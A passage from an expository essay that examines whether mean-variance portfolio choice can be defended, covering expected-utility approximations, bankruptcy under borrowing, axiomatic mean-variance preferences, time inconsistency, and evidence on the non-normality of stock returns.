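Subtracting the naive portfolio's utility and dividing makes the result independent of the arbitrary scale of utility. According to Whelan's summary of their numerical work, the best efficient portfolio came close to maximising expected utility. Pulley similarly found in *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* that, on historical data, the mean-variance portfolios were often virtually identical to those that maximised expected logarithmic utility.

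Samuelson asked for a more concrete measure, the difference between the certainty equivalents of the two portfolios, which he called "gratuitous dead weight loss". In 2003 Cremers, Kritzman and Page calculated it for blends of American stocks, foreign stocks, bonds, private equity and real estate. Three of the five had clearly non-normal returns. On a portfolio of $100 million, the loss was $50 a month for an investor with logarithmic utility. It was $19 for a more risk-averse investor with utility 1 − 1/(1 + R), and $222 for a less risk-averse one with square-root utility. Even the largest loss is less than 0.01 percent of the portfolio a year.

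Options should be a harder test, because their payoffs are highly skewed and do not move in proportion to the price of the underlying share. Hlawitschka (1994) studied portfolios of call options, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price. According to Markowitz, the approximations did quite well with ten different calls in each portfolio. But the buyer of a call cannot lose more than its price, and Hlawitschka kept 10 percent of each portfolio in Treasury securities, so no portfolio could lose everything. The result is therefore little evidence that the approximations work for investors who sell options, who can lose many times the price they received.

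The number of securities may matter too. In *Comparison of Mean-Variance and Exact Utility Maximization in Stock Portfolio Selection*, Amilon (2001) objected that researchers had verified the approximation only for choices among 10 to 20 securities, and set out to test it with nearly 120. With more securities to choose from, an investor who knows the whole return distribution has more ways to exploit skewness, which a mean-variance investor ignores.

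Markowitz also challenged people who prefer other measures of risk, such as the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. He argued that if they accept expected utility, they should show that their measure approximates it better than variance does. In 2012 he knew of no one who had shown this. Kritzman reports that Markowitz's book with Blay made such comparisons across many asset classes, and that these gave no good reason to abandon variance merely because returns are not normal.

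### Borrowing and bankruptcy

The evidence least favourable to this defence concerns investors who borrow. In *Normality, Solvency, and Portfolio Choice* (1986), Grauer compared mean-variance investors with investors who have power utility, a family that includes square-root and logarithmic utility. Returns were approximately normal, and everyone could borrow or lend at a safe rate. Without borrowing, the power investors' portfolios lay very close to the efficient frontier, which plots the highest mean available at each standard deviation.

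The portfolios nevertheless contained very different mixes of risky assets. Because of these differences, the power investors could borrow more than the less risk-averse mean-variance investors and remain solvent, while the mean-variance investors risked bankruptcy. Being close to the frontier was therefore not enough to show that the two kinds of investors would behave alike. Grauer concluded that their policies were less similar than commonly believed.

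Bankruptcy is the weak point of the quadratic approximation because the curve understates how bad it is. Under logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, but the approximation around a zero return gives it a utility of −1.5, the actual utility of losing about 78 percent. An investor in an unborrowed, diversified portfolio rarely comes near such losses, so the error hardly matters. But an investor who holds risky assets worth four times their own wealth loses everything if those assets fall by 25 percent.

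### Whelan's expansion around safe wealth

The studies by Markowitz and his colleagues show that the efficient set usually contains a good portfolio, but they do not provide a formula for choosing it. Whelan's July 2026 article, *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, derives such a formula from a second-order approximation.

The approximation around the mean is awkward here because expected wealth depends on the portfolio, so the point at which we measure the curvature of utility changes with the portfolio. The condition for the best portfolio then contains the third derivative of utility, even though the approximation stops at the second. Textbook derivations avoid this by treating the average excess return as zero in some places but not in others.

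Whelan instead expands utility around the wealth that the investor would have from holding only the safe asset, which is the same whatever the portfolio. To keep the formulas short, let the safe return be zero. An investor with wealth w puts shares x of it into several risky assets with excess returns y, so final wealth is w(1 + x·y), where x·y is the return on the whole portfolio. Then

u(w(1 + x·y)) ≈ u(w) + u′(w)w(x·y) + ½u″(w)w²(x·y)².

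Let m be the list of average excess returns, and let ρ be relative risk aversion at w, which is −w × u″(w)/u′(w). Taking averages, dropping the constant and dividing by u′(w)w, we get the quantity that the investor should maximise:

x·m − (ρ/2) × the average of (x·y)².

The last term involves the average squared return, not the variance. With several assets, we calculate it from the raw second-moment matrix M, whose entries are the average products of each pair of excess returns. The usual covariance matrix Σ subtracts the product of the two means from each entry, so M = Σ + mmᵀ. The best portfolio satisfies

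ρMx = m.

This seems to lead to a different portfolio from the standard one, which is proportional to Σ⁻¹m and has the highest possible Sharpe ratio. But Mx is Σx plus m multiplied by the single number m·x, the portfolio's expected excess return. Moving that part to the right-hand side gives

Σx = (1/ρ − m·x) × m.

The right-hand side is just m multiplied by a number, so x must be a multiple of Σ⁻¹m. The investor holds the standard mix of risky assets after all. To find how much of it, let S be the highest Sharpe ratio. Substituting x = cΣ⁻¹m makes m·x equal to cS², so c = 1/ρ − cS² and

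x = Σ⁻¹m / (ρ(1 + S²)).

The textbook formula is the same except that it lacks the factor 1 + S². Whelan proves the result with a standard identity for inverting matrices and allows for a non-zero safe return, which multiplies all the holdings by the same number.

### The formula with one risky asset

With one risky asset, the formula becomes m/(ρ(s² + m²)), where s is the standard deviation. Take an excess return of 5 percent, a standard deviation of 20 percent and relative risk aversion of 3. The textbook share is

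0.05/(3 × 0.04) = 0.417,

and Whelan's is

0.05/(3 × 0.0425) = 0.392.

The second figure in Whelan's table, which he labels "correct", is the exact solution of an approximate problem, so it need not be closer to the investor's best choice than the textbook figure. Suppose the asset returns 25 percent or −15 percent with equal chances, which gives the required mean and standard deviation. An investor with constant relative risk aversion of 3 does best with a share of 0.434, which is closer to the textbook figure. The second-order approximation omits a cubic term about as large as its correction to the textbook figure. The textbook figure and Whelan's both achieve at least 99 percent of the possible gain in certainty equivalent, and with the Sharpe ratios in Whelan's monthly data the correction is only about 3 percent.

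The formula also implies that when the Sharpe ratio is above 1, a further rise in the asset's mean return makes the investor hold less of it. At a standard deviation of 20 percent, the share held in the asset falls from 0.833 to 0.667 as the mean rises from 20 to 40 percent. Whelan denies that this reflects the satiation point of the approximating quadratic, because at a Sharpe ratio of 1 expected wealth is only halfway to that point. But the remaining distance is just one standard deviation of final wealth.

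The approximation causes the fall in holdings. A higher mean makes the asset more attractive and also makes its holder richer. If absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, both effects lead the investor to hold more. With a quadratic, greater wealth increases risk aversion, and above a Sharpe ratio of 1 this outweighs the asset's greater attractiveness. The problem is unlikely to arise with monthly returns on shares and bonds, but it shows that the local approximation retains some of the defects of quadratic utility.

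### How much utility the formula loses

Whelan tested the formula on monthly American data from July 1926 to February 2026, first with shares and government bonds and then with ten industry portfolios. The investors had constant relative risk aversion between 1 (logarithmic utility) and 5. Whelan compared the formula's portfolio with one computed to maximise average utility over the whole period. A naive portfolio held the same total amount in risky assets but divided it equally among them. The table shows the fraction of the possible gain over the naive portfolio that the formula failed to achieve.

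| Relative risk aversion | Shares and bonds | Ten industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86% | No figure, because wealth became negative |
| 2 | 0.58% | 2.46% |
| 3 | 0.22% | 1.28% |
| 5 | 1.45% | 0.87% |

This is a stricter test than Kroll, Levy and Markowitz's, because the formula must produce a good portfolio without a search of the efficient set. Accounting for skewness and fat tails would also have changed the mix of assets very little. With terms up to the fourth order, shares made up between 36 and 38 percent of the risky holdings in the first dataset, compared with 40 percent under the second-order formula. Jondeau and Rockinger (2006), in *Optimal Portfolio Allocation under Higher Moments*, also used four moments and found that mean-variance analysis was a good approximation when returns were moderately non-normal, but could do badly when they were far from normal.

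The missing figure in the table is for a case in which the formula bankrupted the investor. With ten industries and logarithmic utility, the formula put more than four times the investor's wealth into risky assets, and in at least one month the losses exceeded that wealth. Whelan acknowledges that the second-order rule cannot account for this danger, and excludes the case from the article's main claim, that the formula captures at least 95 percent of the attainable gain. The fourth-order portfolio for the same investor was only about 9 percent smaller in total, and it stayed solvent throughout.

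Borrowing also increases the loss in less extreme cases. For the investor with relative risk aversion of 2, the 2.46 percent shortfall in the ten-industry data amounts to about 0.13 percent of wealth a year. That is still small, but roughly fifty times the largest loss that Cremers, Kritzman and Page found.

In the test, the formula uses accurate means and covariances from the same century of data used to evaluate the results. As Whelan notes, the test therefore does not address the separate problem of estimating them in advance.

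### Whether the defence needs any assumptions

The earlier version of Whelan's argument, *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, lists quadratic utility, elliptical returns and excess returns close to zero, and states that "none of these assumptions are necessary". The derivation does need only a smooth concave utility function and returns with finite moments, but those conditions don't guarantee that the resulting approximation is accurate. Whelan concedes in the same article that accuracy depends on the higher moments of the portfolio's return being moderate.

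The result is also consistent with the proof that only quadratic utility makes a mean-variance function agree with expected utility on all lotteries. Whelan replaces the investor's utility function with a quadratic one, with a satiation point at w(1 + 1/ρ), and then solves the resulting problem exactly. The one-asset formula is the same as that derived earlier for quadratic utility, with this satiation point in place of a. The argument therefore supports the claim that mean-variance choices are near-optimal when risks are moderate, but not that they agree exactly with the original utility function.

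*Necessary Conditions for Mean-Variance Analysis*, a textbook chapter, makes the stronger claim that the approximation is exceptionally good in almost all cases. The evidence supports this for diversified portfolios without much borrowing, but not for every investment with a modest variance.

Suppose an asset earns 1 percent more than the safe return in 199 months out of 200 and loses 50 percent in the remaining month, as a strategy of selling insurance against crashes might. Its average excess return is 0.745 percent a month, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percent. For an investor with constant relative risk aversion of 3, Whelan's formula gives a share of 184 percent of wealth, which requires borrowing. A crash would then destroy 92 percent of the investor's wealth. For this investor, holding the portfolio is as bad as losing 24 percent of wealth with certainty. The investor's best share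 is about 73 percent.

Markowitz's condition still holds in this example. With one risky asset and a safe one, every positive holding is efficient, including the best one. But Markowitz also claimed that an investor can approximately maximise expected utility by choosing carefully from the efficient set, even if nobody knows the investor's utility function. Whether this second claim holds depends on what the investor sees when choosing. If the asset had the same mean and standard deviation but nearly normal returns, the best share would be about 190 percent. An investor who sees only those two numbers cannot tell which case applies.

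## Mean-variance preferences without expected utility

Every defence so far tries to reconcile mean-variance choices with expected utility, exactly or approximately. A more radical defence is that people may care about mean and variance directly, without needing a utility function to justify it. Qu, in *Subjective Mean Variance Preferences Without Expected Utility* (2017), notes that experiments have found systematic violations of expected utility. Researchers and practitioners already use mean-variance functions without assuming expected utility, although Qu calls the theoretical foundations for this "scant".

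A person who scores lotteries by a continuous function of mean and variance satisfies the completeness, transitivity and continuity axioms and violates only independence. That is why an even mixture of lottery A and a sure 64 could score slightly less than either, although the two had the same score. On the direct view this is not a mistake, because not knowing which of two unequal lotteries one will get adds spread, and a person who dislikes spread has a reason to dislike that too.

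### Independence among lotteries with equal means

Mixing two lotteries with the same mean adds no extra spread, so the variance of the mixture is just the average of their variances. A mean-variance person therefore satisfies independence among lotteries with equal means. Yutaka Nakamura uses this in *Mean-Variance Utility*, which proves that preferences over lotteries with finitely many payoffs come from a mean-variance function if and only if they meet these conditions:

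- Preferences are complete and transitive, and every lottery has a certainty equivalent.
- Independence and a weak form of continuity hold among lotteries with the same mean.
- A lottery and its mirror image around the mean are equally good.
- If a coin toss adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the person must attach one lottery to each side, they want the lottery with the higher mean on the losing side. If the means are equal, they do not care.
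- Adding the same sure amount to every payoff makes a lottery better.

The middle three conditions imply that the person ranks lotteries with equal means by variance alone, although none of the conditions mentions variance. The coin-toss condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose that the toss pays 36 or 100, and that the person must also take a fair gamble of plus or minus 20 after one of the two outcomes. The condition requires them to be indifferent about which outcome that is. A person with square-root utility would rather take the gamble after winning 100, when they can better afford to lose. They value that arrangement at about 63.6 and the other at about 62.

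Only the last condition requires a person to prefer more money, and only when every payoff rises by the same amount. A person can therefore meet all the conditions and still refuse a free lottery ticket, which raises one payoff and leaves the others unchanged.

Further conditions narrow the formula. If a sure change in wealth never affects the person's attitude to a gamble, the score is the mean minus a function of the variance. If scaling all payoffs up or down does not affect that attitude either, the score is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. No utility function could produce this formula for normal lotteries, but it is acceptable here because preferences need not follow expected utility.

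Epstein (1985), in *Decreasing Risk Aversion and Mean-Variance Analysis*, derived mean-variance functions from conditions requiring that risk aversion fall as people get richer. This is surprising because under quadratic utility, risk aversion rises with wealth. Without the independence axiom, however, the weight on variance can fall as the mean rises. For example, suppose a person values risky wealth at its mean minus a penalty, where the penalty is the variance divided by twice the mean. That person would pay 2.5 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 at a wealth of 20, but only about 0.6 at a wealth of 80. Arrow and Pratt's objection therefore does not apply to mean-variance preferences in general.

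Epstein's conditions must be stronger than ordinary decreasing risk aversion, since square-root utility has that property but is not a mean-variance function. Nakamura explains that in the version with constant risk aversion, a person's attitude to risk must stay the same when their wealth changes from any *random* amount to any other. The score is then the mean minus a fixed multiple of the variance. Epstein also assumes that the score changes smoothly with the lottery. The resulting functions rise with the mean at a given variance, but this again does not prevent dominated choices.

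Few of the preferences these systems allow would also satisfy a dominance condition. According to Nakamura, Peter Fishburn showed that if a person is indifferent between lotteries with the same mean and variance, even a weak form of dominance forces them always to prefer the higher mean and to use variance only to break ties.

### Additivity over independent lotteries

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, derive the textbook formula from three properties of a person's certainty equivalents:

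- A sure amount is worth itself.
- Spreading out a lottery's payoffs without changing the mean never makes it more valuable.
- Two independent lotteries together are worth the sum of their separate values.

If these conditions hold for all lotteries with finite moments, the certainty equivalent must be the mean minus k times the variance, for some k ≥ 0.

The proof relies on a theorem about background risk. If X and Y have the same mean and X has the lower variance, there is independent noise Z for which X + Z second-order dominates Y + Z. The second property then makes X + Z at least as valuable as Y + Z. By additivity, we can subtract the value of Z from both sides, so X is at least as valuable as Y. Therefore, only the variance can matter among lotteries with equal means. Since the variances and values of independent lotteries both add, the deduction for risk has to be proportional to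 the variance.

Which preferences satisfy the three properties depends on the range of lotteries considered. Exponential utility also satisfies all three if payoffs are bounded. It is excluded when payoffs are unrestricted because some lotteries with finite moments, such as a lognormally distributed loss, have an expected exponential utility of minus infinity and therefore no certainty equivalent. A person who never has to evaluate such lotteries can accept the three properties and still maximise expected utility.

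Additivity is also questionable as a description of sensible preferences. With a weight of 0.05 on variance, a free ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning 100 is worth −3.95, so a hundred independent tickets are worth −395, even though the holder cannot lose and will more likely than not win something.

The second property, like Nakamura's last condition, does not rule this out. Pomatto and colleagues show that if first-order dominance replaces that property, the mean is the only possible certainty equivalent. If X has a higher mean than Y, some independent noise Z makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z, so by the same argument X must be at least as valuable as Y. A risk-averse person therefore cannot both have additive values over this whole range of lotteries and respect first-order dominance.

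They also suggest that background risk may justify paying attention to means and variances in practice. If someone already bears a suitable independent risk with a standard deviation of $3,525, accepting an even bet to win $12 or lose $10 first-order dominates refusing it. They consider that standard deviation plausible for risks such as unemployment or changes in house prices. But the result favours the higher mean whatever the variance. It therefore supports Fishburn's ranking, which uses variance only to break ties, and does not support giving up some of the mean for a lower variance.

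### Monotone mean-variance preferences

A mean-variance function can reject free gains because variance penalises high payoffs as well as low ones. In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009) replace the function with the closest one that never falls when payoffs rise. The new function assigns each payoff the highest mean-variance value the investor could reach if free to throw some of the money away.

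A person who scores lotteries by the mean minus c times the variance gains from throwing money away only when a payoff is more than 1/(2c) above the mean, the same limit as in the test for dominated choices. If a lottery has no such payoffs, the two scores are equal. Otherwise the person caps the payoffs at 1/(2c) above the mean of the capped lottery. With c = 0.05, the holder of the free ticket gets the highest score by keeping only about 10.1 of the prize of 100. The capped ticket has a mean of 0.101 and a variance of 1.01, so its score is about 0.05 instead of −3.95, and the person accepts it.

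Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2026), in *Cash-Invariant Hull Representation of Divergence Preferences*, give equivalent formulas. Allowing for the weight c, the monotone score of a lottery with payoff x is the smallest value of

average of xZ + (1/4c) × average of (Z − 1)²,

where Z multiplies the probability of each outcome, cannot be negative and averages 1. The person considers pessimistic alternatives to the stated probabilities, and the second term limits how far these can depart from them. Without the ban on negative Z, the formula gives the ordinary mean-variance score. For the free ticket, the minimising Z is then −8.9 if the ticket wins, so the ordinary score treats the win as if it had a negative probability.

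Their other formula connects the scores to quadratic utility. The ordinary score is what a person gets by choosing the best quadratic utility function for each lottery, whose satiation point is always 1/(2c) above the lottery's mean. The monotone score uses the same functions but makes them flat beyond the satiation point. The formula also explains the dislike of mixtures, since a person must use one function to evaluate both lotteries in a mixture. Sarver (2018), in *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences*, interprets a wider class of such preferences similarly, as if people chose their own attitude to risk from a feasible set.

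The repair leaves some odd ties. The 1 percent ticket gets the same score for every prize above 10.1, so the person is indifferent between a 1 percent chance of 100 and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. Wang and Chen (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, remove the ties by requiring Z to stay above some positive floor. With a floor of 0.1, the two tickets are worth about 0.14 and 1.04. The mean and variance don't determine the floor, so the person has to choose it.

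Both repairs also leave the person indifferent to skewness among ordinary lotteries. With c = 1/256, the mirror-image lotteries from the first section still have the same score, since no payoff is more than 128 above the mean. A defender can reply that indifference to skewness is a matter of taste, and that Nakamura's mirror-image condition makes this indifference explicit. This is a fair defense of someone who has that taste, but it gives no one else a reason to adopt it.

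*Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* finds that the ordinary and monotone criteria have exactly the same optimal strategies in its model of continuous trading. Unlike the holder of a lottery ticket, investors in this model can keep adjusting their holdings to avoid ending up with payoffs they do not value.

### Blavatskyy's modification

Pavlo Blavatskyy (2010), in *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance*, changes the measure of risk instead. The score is

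expected utility − ρ × semideviation,

where the semideviation is the average amount by which utility falls short of its expected value, counting zero when it does not, and ρ is a constant between −1 and 1. A positive ρ penalises dispersion.

This respects dominance because raising a payoff never increases the penalty by more than it increases expected utility. Suppose a payoff with probability p rises enough to add d to its utility. Expected utility then rises by pd, and the semideviation changes by at most pd in either direction, however large the payoff is. The change in variance has no such limit. If utility equals money and ρ = 0.5, the free ticket is worth 0.505.

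The model also allows people to treat repeated bets differently from single ones. Paul Samuelson had a colleague who refused an even bet to win $200 or lose $100 but was willing to take a hundred of them. Under any additive rule, someone who rejects one bet must reject the hundred. With ρ = 0.8 and utility equal to money, the single bet scores 50 − 0.8 × 75 = −10 under Blavatskyy's formula, while a hundred bets score about 4,520.

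The model is more a replacement for mean-variance analysis than a defence of it. It requires a utility function and the whole distribution, and it reduces to expected utility when ρ is zero.

### Inconsistent plans over time

Dropping independence creates a further problem when people make choices in stages. Feys (2026), in *Avellaneda—Stoikov and Cartea—Jaimungal as One Framework*, gives an example with the score "mean minus half the variance". A coin toss decides whether a lottery pays 5 or leads to an even bet to win or lose 1. The alternative is a sure loss of 0.5, which scores −0.5. After the toss, the lottery scores either 5 or −0.5, so it is at least as good as the sure loss whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, the lottery has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 6.75, so it scores −0.875 and the person prefers the sure loss.

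The penalty on gains causes the reversal in this example. The monotone version caps the payoff of 5 at 2, which raises the score before the toss to 0.25 and removes it. But other reversals remain. Suppose the score is the mean minus 1/256 of the variance, and a person will receive lottery A (36 or 100) if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. They can change the prize for heads to a sure 63.

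| Prize for heads | Score before the toss | Score after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 27.48 | 64 |
| A sure 63 | 27.62 | 63 |

Before the toss, the person prefers the sure 63 because the higher mean of A widens the gap between heads and tails, which adds to the variance. After heads, that gap no longer matters, so they prefer A. No payoff is far enough above the mean for the monotone version to differ. A trader could charge the person 0.1 to switch to the sure 63 before the toss and, after heads, 0.9 to switch back, leaving them with A again but 1 poorer.

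In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz described two ways to deal with such conflicts. One is to commit to the original plan, which an investor might do by giving a fund manager fixed instructions. *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2012) calls commitment a common way to avoid the problem. But *Equilibrium for regular-singular control under mean-variance criterion* (2026) objects that it requires a rational person to follow a policy their future self no longer considers best.

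Strotz's other answer, as *Variance strikes back* (2025) quotes it, is to choose "the best plan among those that (they) will actually follow". In the example, the person foresees switching back to A and so does not pay for the first switch. This prevents the trader from exploiting them, but they score 27.48 instead of the 27.62 that commitment would have given.

Many recent papers compute plans of this second kind by treating the investor's present and future selves as players in a game. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (Wang, Chen and Liu, 2025) finds that monotone investors who plan this way put more into the risky asset than ordinary mean-variance investors do, though the gap narrows over time. So the two criteria can lead to different consistent plans even where their optimal strategies under commitment are the same. For one definition of equilibrium,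 however, the paper finds that unless the interest rate is high enough, the investor may still have a reason to make small deviations from the plan.

Defenders can also point out that rival measures of risk share the problem of time inconsistency. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) shows that a criterion that averages a lottery's outcomes, giving worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones, is time consistent in every setting only if the weights are equal, which makes it the mean. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, fails this test, although banking regulators have adopted it.

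Expected utility does not have this problem, because under independence the tails branch has no effect on which prize the person wants for heads. Feys assumes that a sure dollar always adds a dollar of value, having nothing is worth zero, the person favours diversification, only the distribution of payoffs matters, and plans are consistent over time. Feys proves that the value of a lottery with bounded payoffs must then be its certainty equivalent under exponential utility. So a person who likes the mean minus a multiple of the variance because sure money adds to it one for one must return to expected utility if they also want to keep to their plans without binding themselves. This argument applies to most investors, but not to someone who makes a single choice and never revises it.

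## Whether real returns and real preferences fit the assumptions

Whether returns have a suitable distribution and whether people have quadratic utility are empirical questions. The evidence on the distribution of returns goes back more than sixty years and is much better than the evidence on how attitudes to risk change with wealth.

### Daily returns

Benoit Mandelbrot (1963) and Eugene Fama (1965) first drew wide attention to price changes that were far from normally distributed. Mandelbrot thought the tails might be so fat that the variance is infinite, which would leave mean-variance analysis without a usable measure of risk. Later data do not support infinite variance. *The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical* (Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, 2010) states that, over periods from a few minutes to a day, the chance of a return larger than x falls roughly like x to a power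 between −3 and −5, and any power below −2 gives a finite variance.

The usual measure of fat tails is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. *Financial Time Series* (2014) applied the Jarque-Bera test, which combines skewness and kurtosis, to six national share indexes. The test rejects normality at the 5 percent level if its statistic exceeds about 6, and the statistics for these indexes ranged from about 4,000 to 24,000. But for any given departure from normality, the statistic grows in proportion to the number of observations, so a huge value may only reflect a large sample.

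Kurtosis is a better guide to the size of the departure from normality, though a few days can dominate it. Lewis (2019), in *Option-based Equity Risk Premiums*, reports a kurtosis of 21.6 for daily American market returns from January 1987 to April 2019. Starting the sample a year later, which leaves out the crash of October 1987, lowers the figure to 11.4. Both figures are far above the normal distribution's value of 3.

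### Adding returns over time

Few investors choose a new portfolio every day, and over longer periods the distribution of returns should be closer to normal. Daily log returns, the logarithms of one plus the ordinary returns, add up to the log return for the whole period. If they were independent and identically distributed, the skewness of the total would be the daily skewness divided by the square root of the number of days, and the excess of its kurtosis over 3 would be the daily excess divided by the number of days. The table compares this prediction with Lewis's figures for American shares since 1926.

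| Period | Skewness | Kurtosis | Predicted skewness | Predicted kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | −0.43 | 20.5 | | |
| Month | −0.56 | 9.9 | −0.09 | 3.8 |
| Year | −1.08 | 6.9 | −0.03 | 3.1 |

(The annual figures cover the S&P 500 and its predecessor, and the others cover all listed American shares.) Kurtosis falls much more slowly than predicted, and skewness becomes more negative instead of disappearing.

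Neuberger and Payne (2021), in *The Skewness of the Stock Market at Long Horizons*, explain why stock returns remain non-normal over long periods. Volatile days cluster together, which keeps the tails fat. Volatility also tends to rise after prices fall, so large moves are more likely to follow a bad month than a good one. This makes annual returns negatively skewed even if daily returns are symmetric. Using daily data, they estimate skewness of −1.49 for monthly returns, −1.41 for annual returns and −0.66 for five-year returns. If returns were independent, a monthly skewness of −1.49 would imply only −0.43 for a year and −0.19 for five years.

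None of these estimates is precise. Neuberger and Payne note that even if returns are normal, the ordinary method needs 600 observations, or 50 years of monthly returns, to estimate skewness with a standard error of 0.1. For the last 50 years of actual monthly returns, the ordinary estimate is −0.98 with a standard error of 0.3. The sign can also change from one period to another. *Tail Risk Premia for Long-Term Equity Investors* (2016) reports that S&P 500 futures had negative skewness in daily returns and positive skewness in monthly returns in 1996–2001, and the reverse in the two six-year periods that followed. The slow decline of kurtosis is a more consistent finding.

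Returns in other markets also come somewhat closer to a normal distribution when measured over longer periods. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023) found that every stock examined had lower kurtosis in one-hour returns than in one-minute returns, but still higher than a normal distribution's. *Stylized facts of the Indian Stock Market* (2019) tested fifty shares and rejected normality less often as the return period lengthened from a day to a quarter.

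Tests on returns over longer periods have fewer observations, which by itself makes them reject normality less often. *Financial Time Series* rejected normality for daily, weekly and monthly returns on the Mexican index from 1991 to 2011, but not for quarterly returns. Twenty years contain only 80 quarters, and a sample of that size with no skewness and a kurtosis of 4.3 would pass the test. But the small sample doesn't fully explain the result. If quarterly returns had the same skewness and kurtosis as the monthly ones, the test statistic would have been about 26, still a clear rejection.

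### Compounding

Even if log returns became exactly normal, final wealth would not, because it depends on the ordinary return. A normal log return gives a lognormal ordinary return, which has positive skewness. For a market with a volatility of 17 percent a year and no drift, Neuberger and Payne calculate that the skewness of the ordinary return rises from 0.52 over one year to 1.93 over ten, and its excess kurtosis rises from 0.48 to 7.28.

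Adam Farago and Erik Hjalmarsson conclude, in an abstract reprinted by The Capital Spectator (2021), that under reasonable assumptions returns over more than five years will be positively skewed, for portfolios as well as individual shares. The normal justification therefore does not clearly apply at any holding period. Returns over short periods have tails that are too fat, and compounding skews returns over long periods to the right. Skewness may be zero at some period in between, but a distribution with zero skewness is not necessarily normal.

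The lognormal distribution does not fit well either. Oh and Wachter (2018), in *Cross-sectional Skewness*, compared returns across individual shares with a standard lognormal model. Monthly returns were far more skewed than the model predicts, and long-run returns were much less skewed.

### Joint ellipticity

Elliptical distributions can have fat tails, so the exact justification could still hold if assets are jointly elliptical. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud tested this on the daily returns of 1,500 American stocks from 1995 to 2009. For any elliptical distribution, the chance that two stocks both end the day below their medians is

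1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

where ρ is their correlation. Uncorrelated stocks should both be below their medians exactly a quarter of the time. In the data it happened more often, in every period, for large and small companies, and in Japan. Simulated elliptical returns with the same correlations showed no such excess.

They trace the failure to the assumption that one random factor scales the volatility of every stock. If that were true, a large move in one stock would make a large move in another more likely even when their returns were uncorrelated. In the data, highly correlated pairs fit a multivariate t distribution reasonably well, but this link almost vanishes as the correlation approaches zero. That finding is also hard to reconcile with the skewed model of Schuhmacher and colleagues, because its noise has a single common scale.

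Because stocks have separate sources of volatility, diversification thins the tails of a portfolio's returns as well as reducing their variance. An investor who looks only at the variance will therefore undervalue diversification. But Chicheportiche and Bouchaud also found that stocks usually fall sharply together more often than they rise sharply together, and diversification does little to protect against these joint falls.

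Babić, Ley and Palangetić (2020), in *Elliptical Symmetry Tests in R*, applied six tests of ellipticity to daily returns on the American, Canadian and Mexican share indexes from 2000 to 2020, one year at a time. They first removed predictable changes in volatility. They conclude that the returns were not elliptical at least half of the time. For 2008, five of the six tests rejected ellipticity at the 5 percent level, and the other gave a p-value of 0.11. In 2012–2013 and most of 2015–2017, the tests rarely rejected it. The rejections show only that mean-variance analysis is not exact for every risk-averse investor, although Babić and colleagues say that the rejections invalidate it.

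Koldanov (2019), in *Testing new property of elliptical model for stock returns distribution*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ellipticity. Under ellipticity, the probability that two stocks' returns are on the same side of their averages on a given day equals the probability that both returns rise or both fall from one day to the next. Using data from 2003 to 2014, Koldanov did not reject this equality for American, British and German stocks, but rejected it for Chinese stocks in five of the twelve years.

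This is weak support, because the test can detect only very large departures. A hundred stocks form 4,950 pairs, and after a correction for multiple comparisons, the two probabilities must differ by more than 0.3 in a year of data before the test rejects. Other tests miss departures of a different kind. *Optimal tests for elliptical symmetry* (2019) simulated samples from an even mixture of two normal distributions. A test that assumed a centre of zero rejected ellipticity in 94 percent of samples when the two components were centred at 0 and −1, but in only 5 percent, no better than chance, when they were further apart, at 1 and −1.

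### Effects on the choice of portfolio

For an investor with constant relative risk aversion R, variance costs about (R/2)σ² of wealth and negative skewness about R(R + 1)/6 × |skewness| × σ³. Dividing the second by the first gives

cost of skewness / cost of variance ≈ (R + 1)/3 × |skewness| × σ.

If returns were independent, this ratio would be the same at every horizon, because skewness would fall exactly as fast as σ rises. With R = 3, a volatility of 17 percent a year and Neuberger and Payne's estimates, the ratio is about 10 percent for a month, 32 percent for a year and 33 percent for five years. Skewness therefore matters little to an investor who rebalances every month, but it matters substantially to one who commits money for a year.

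Neuberger and Payne express the same effect as the extra return an investor would need to put everything into shares for a year. Negative skewness raises this extra return from 2.9 to 3.1 percent if R is 1, from 8.7 to 11.4 percent if R is 3, and from 14.5 to 22.5 percent if R is 5. The value of R is uncertain. Lewis estimates it at about 3, but mentions a survey of earlier studies whose estimates ranged from 0 to 55.

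A change in the best portfolio need not cost much. Suppose shares return 6 percent more than a safe asset over a year, with a standard deviation of 17 percent, and that the safe return is zero. Compare two distributions with this mean and standard deviation and a kurtosis of about 3:

| Possible returns on shares | Skewness | Best share of wealth, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 35.4% or −23.4% with probability 1/6 each, otherwise 6% | 0 | 69% |
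| 14.8% with probability 0.788, otherwise −26.8% | −1.41 | 56% |

An investor who holds 69 percent in shares when returns follow the second distribution loses the equivalent of 0.12 percent of wealth, or about 6 percent of the benefit of owning shares at all. The example probably overstates the problem, because Neuberger and Payne's measure is closer to the skewness of log returns, which are more negatively skewed than ordinary returns.

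With monthly returns, the departure from the assumptions is easy to detect but hardly affects the portfolio. Whelan regressed the true utility of monthly portfolio returns on its quadratic approximation, which would give a slope of 1 if the approximation were exact. For shares and bonds, the slope differs significantly from 1 at the 1 percent level for every investor considered, but the approximation still explains at least 97 percent of the variation in utility. In a portfolio of ten industries, allowing for skewness and kurtosis changes each industry's share of the risky holdings by at most 1.5 percentage points.

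### Options, loans and insurance

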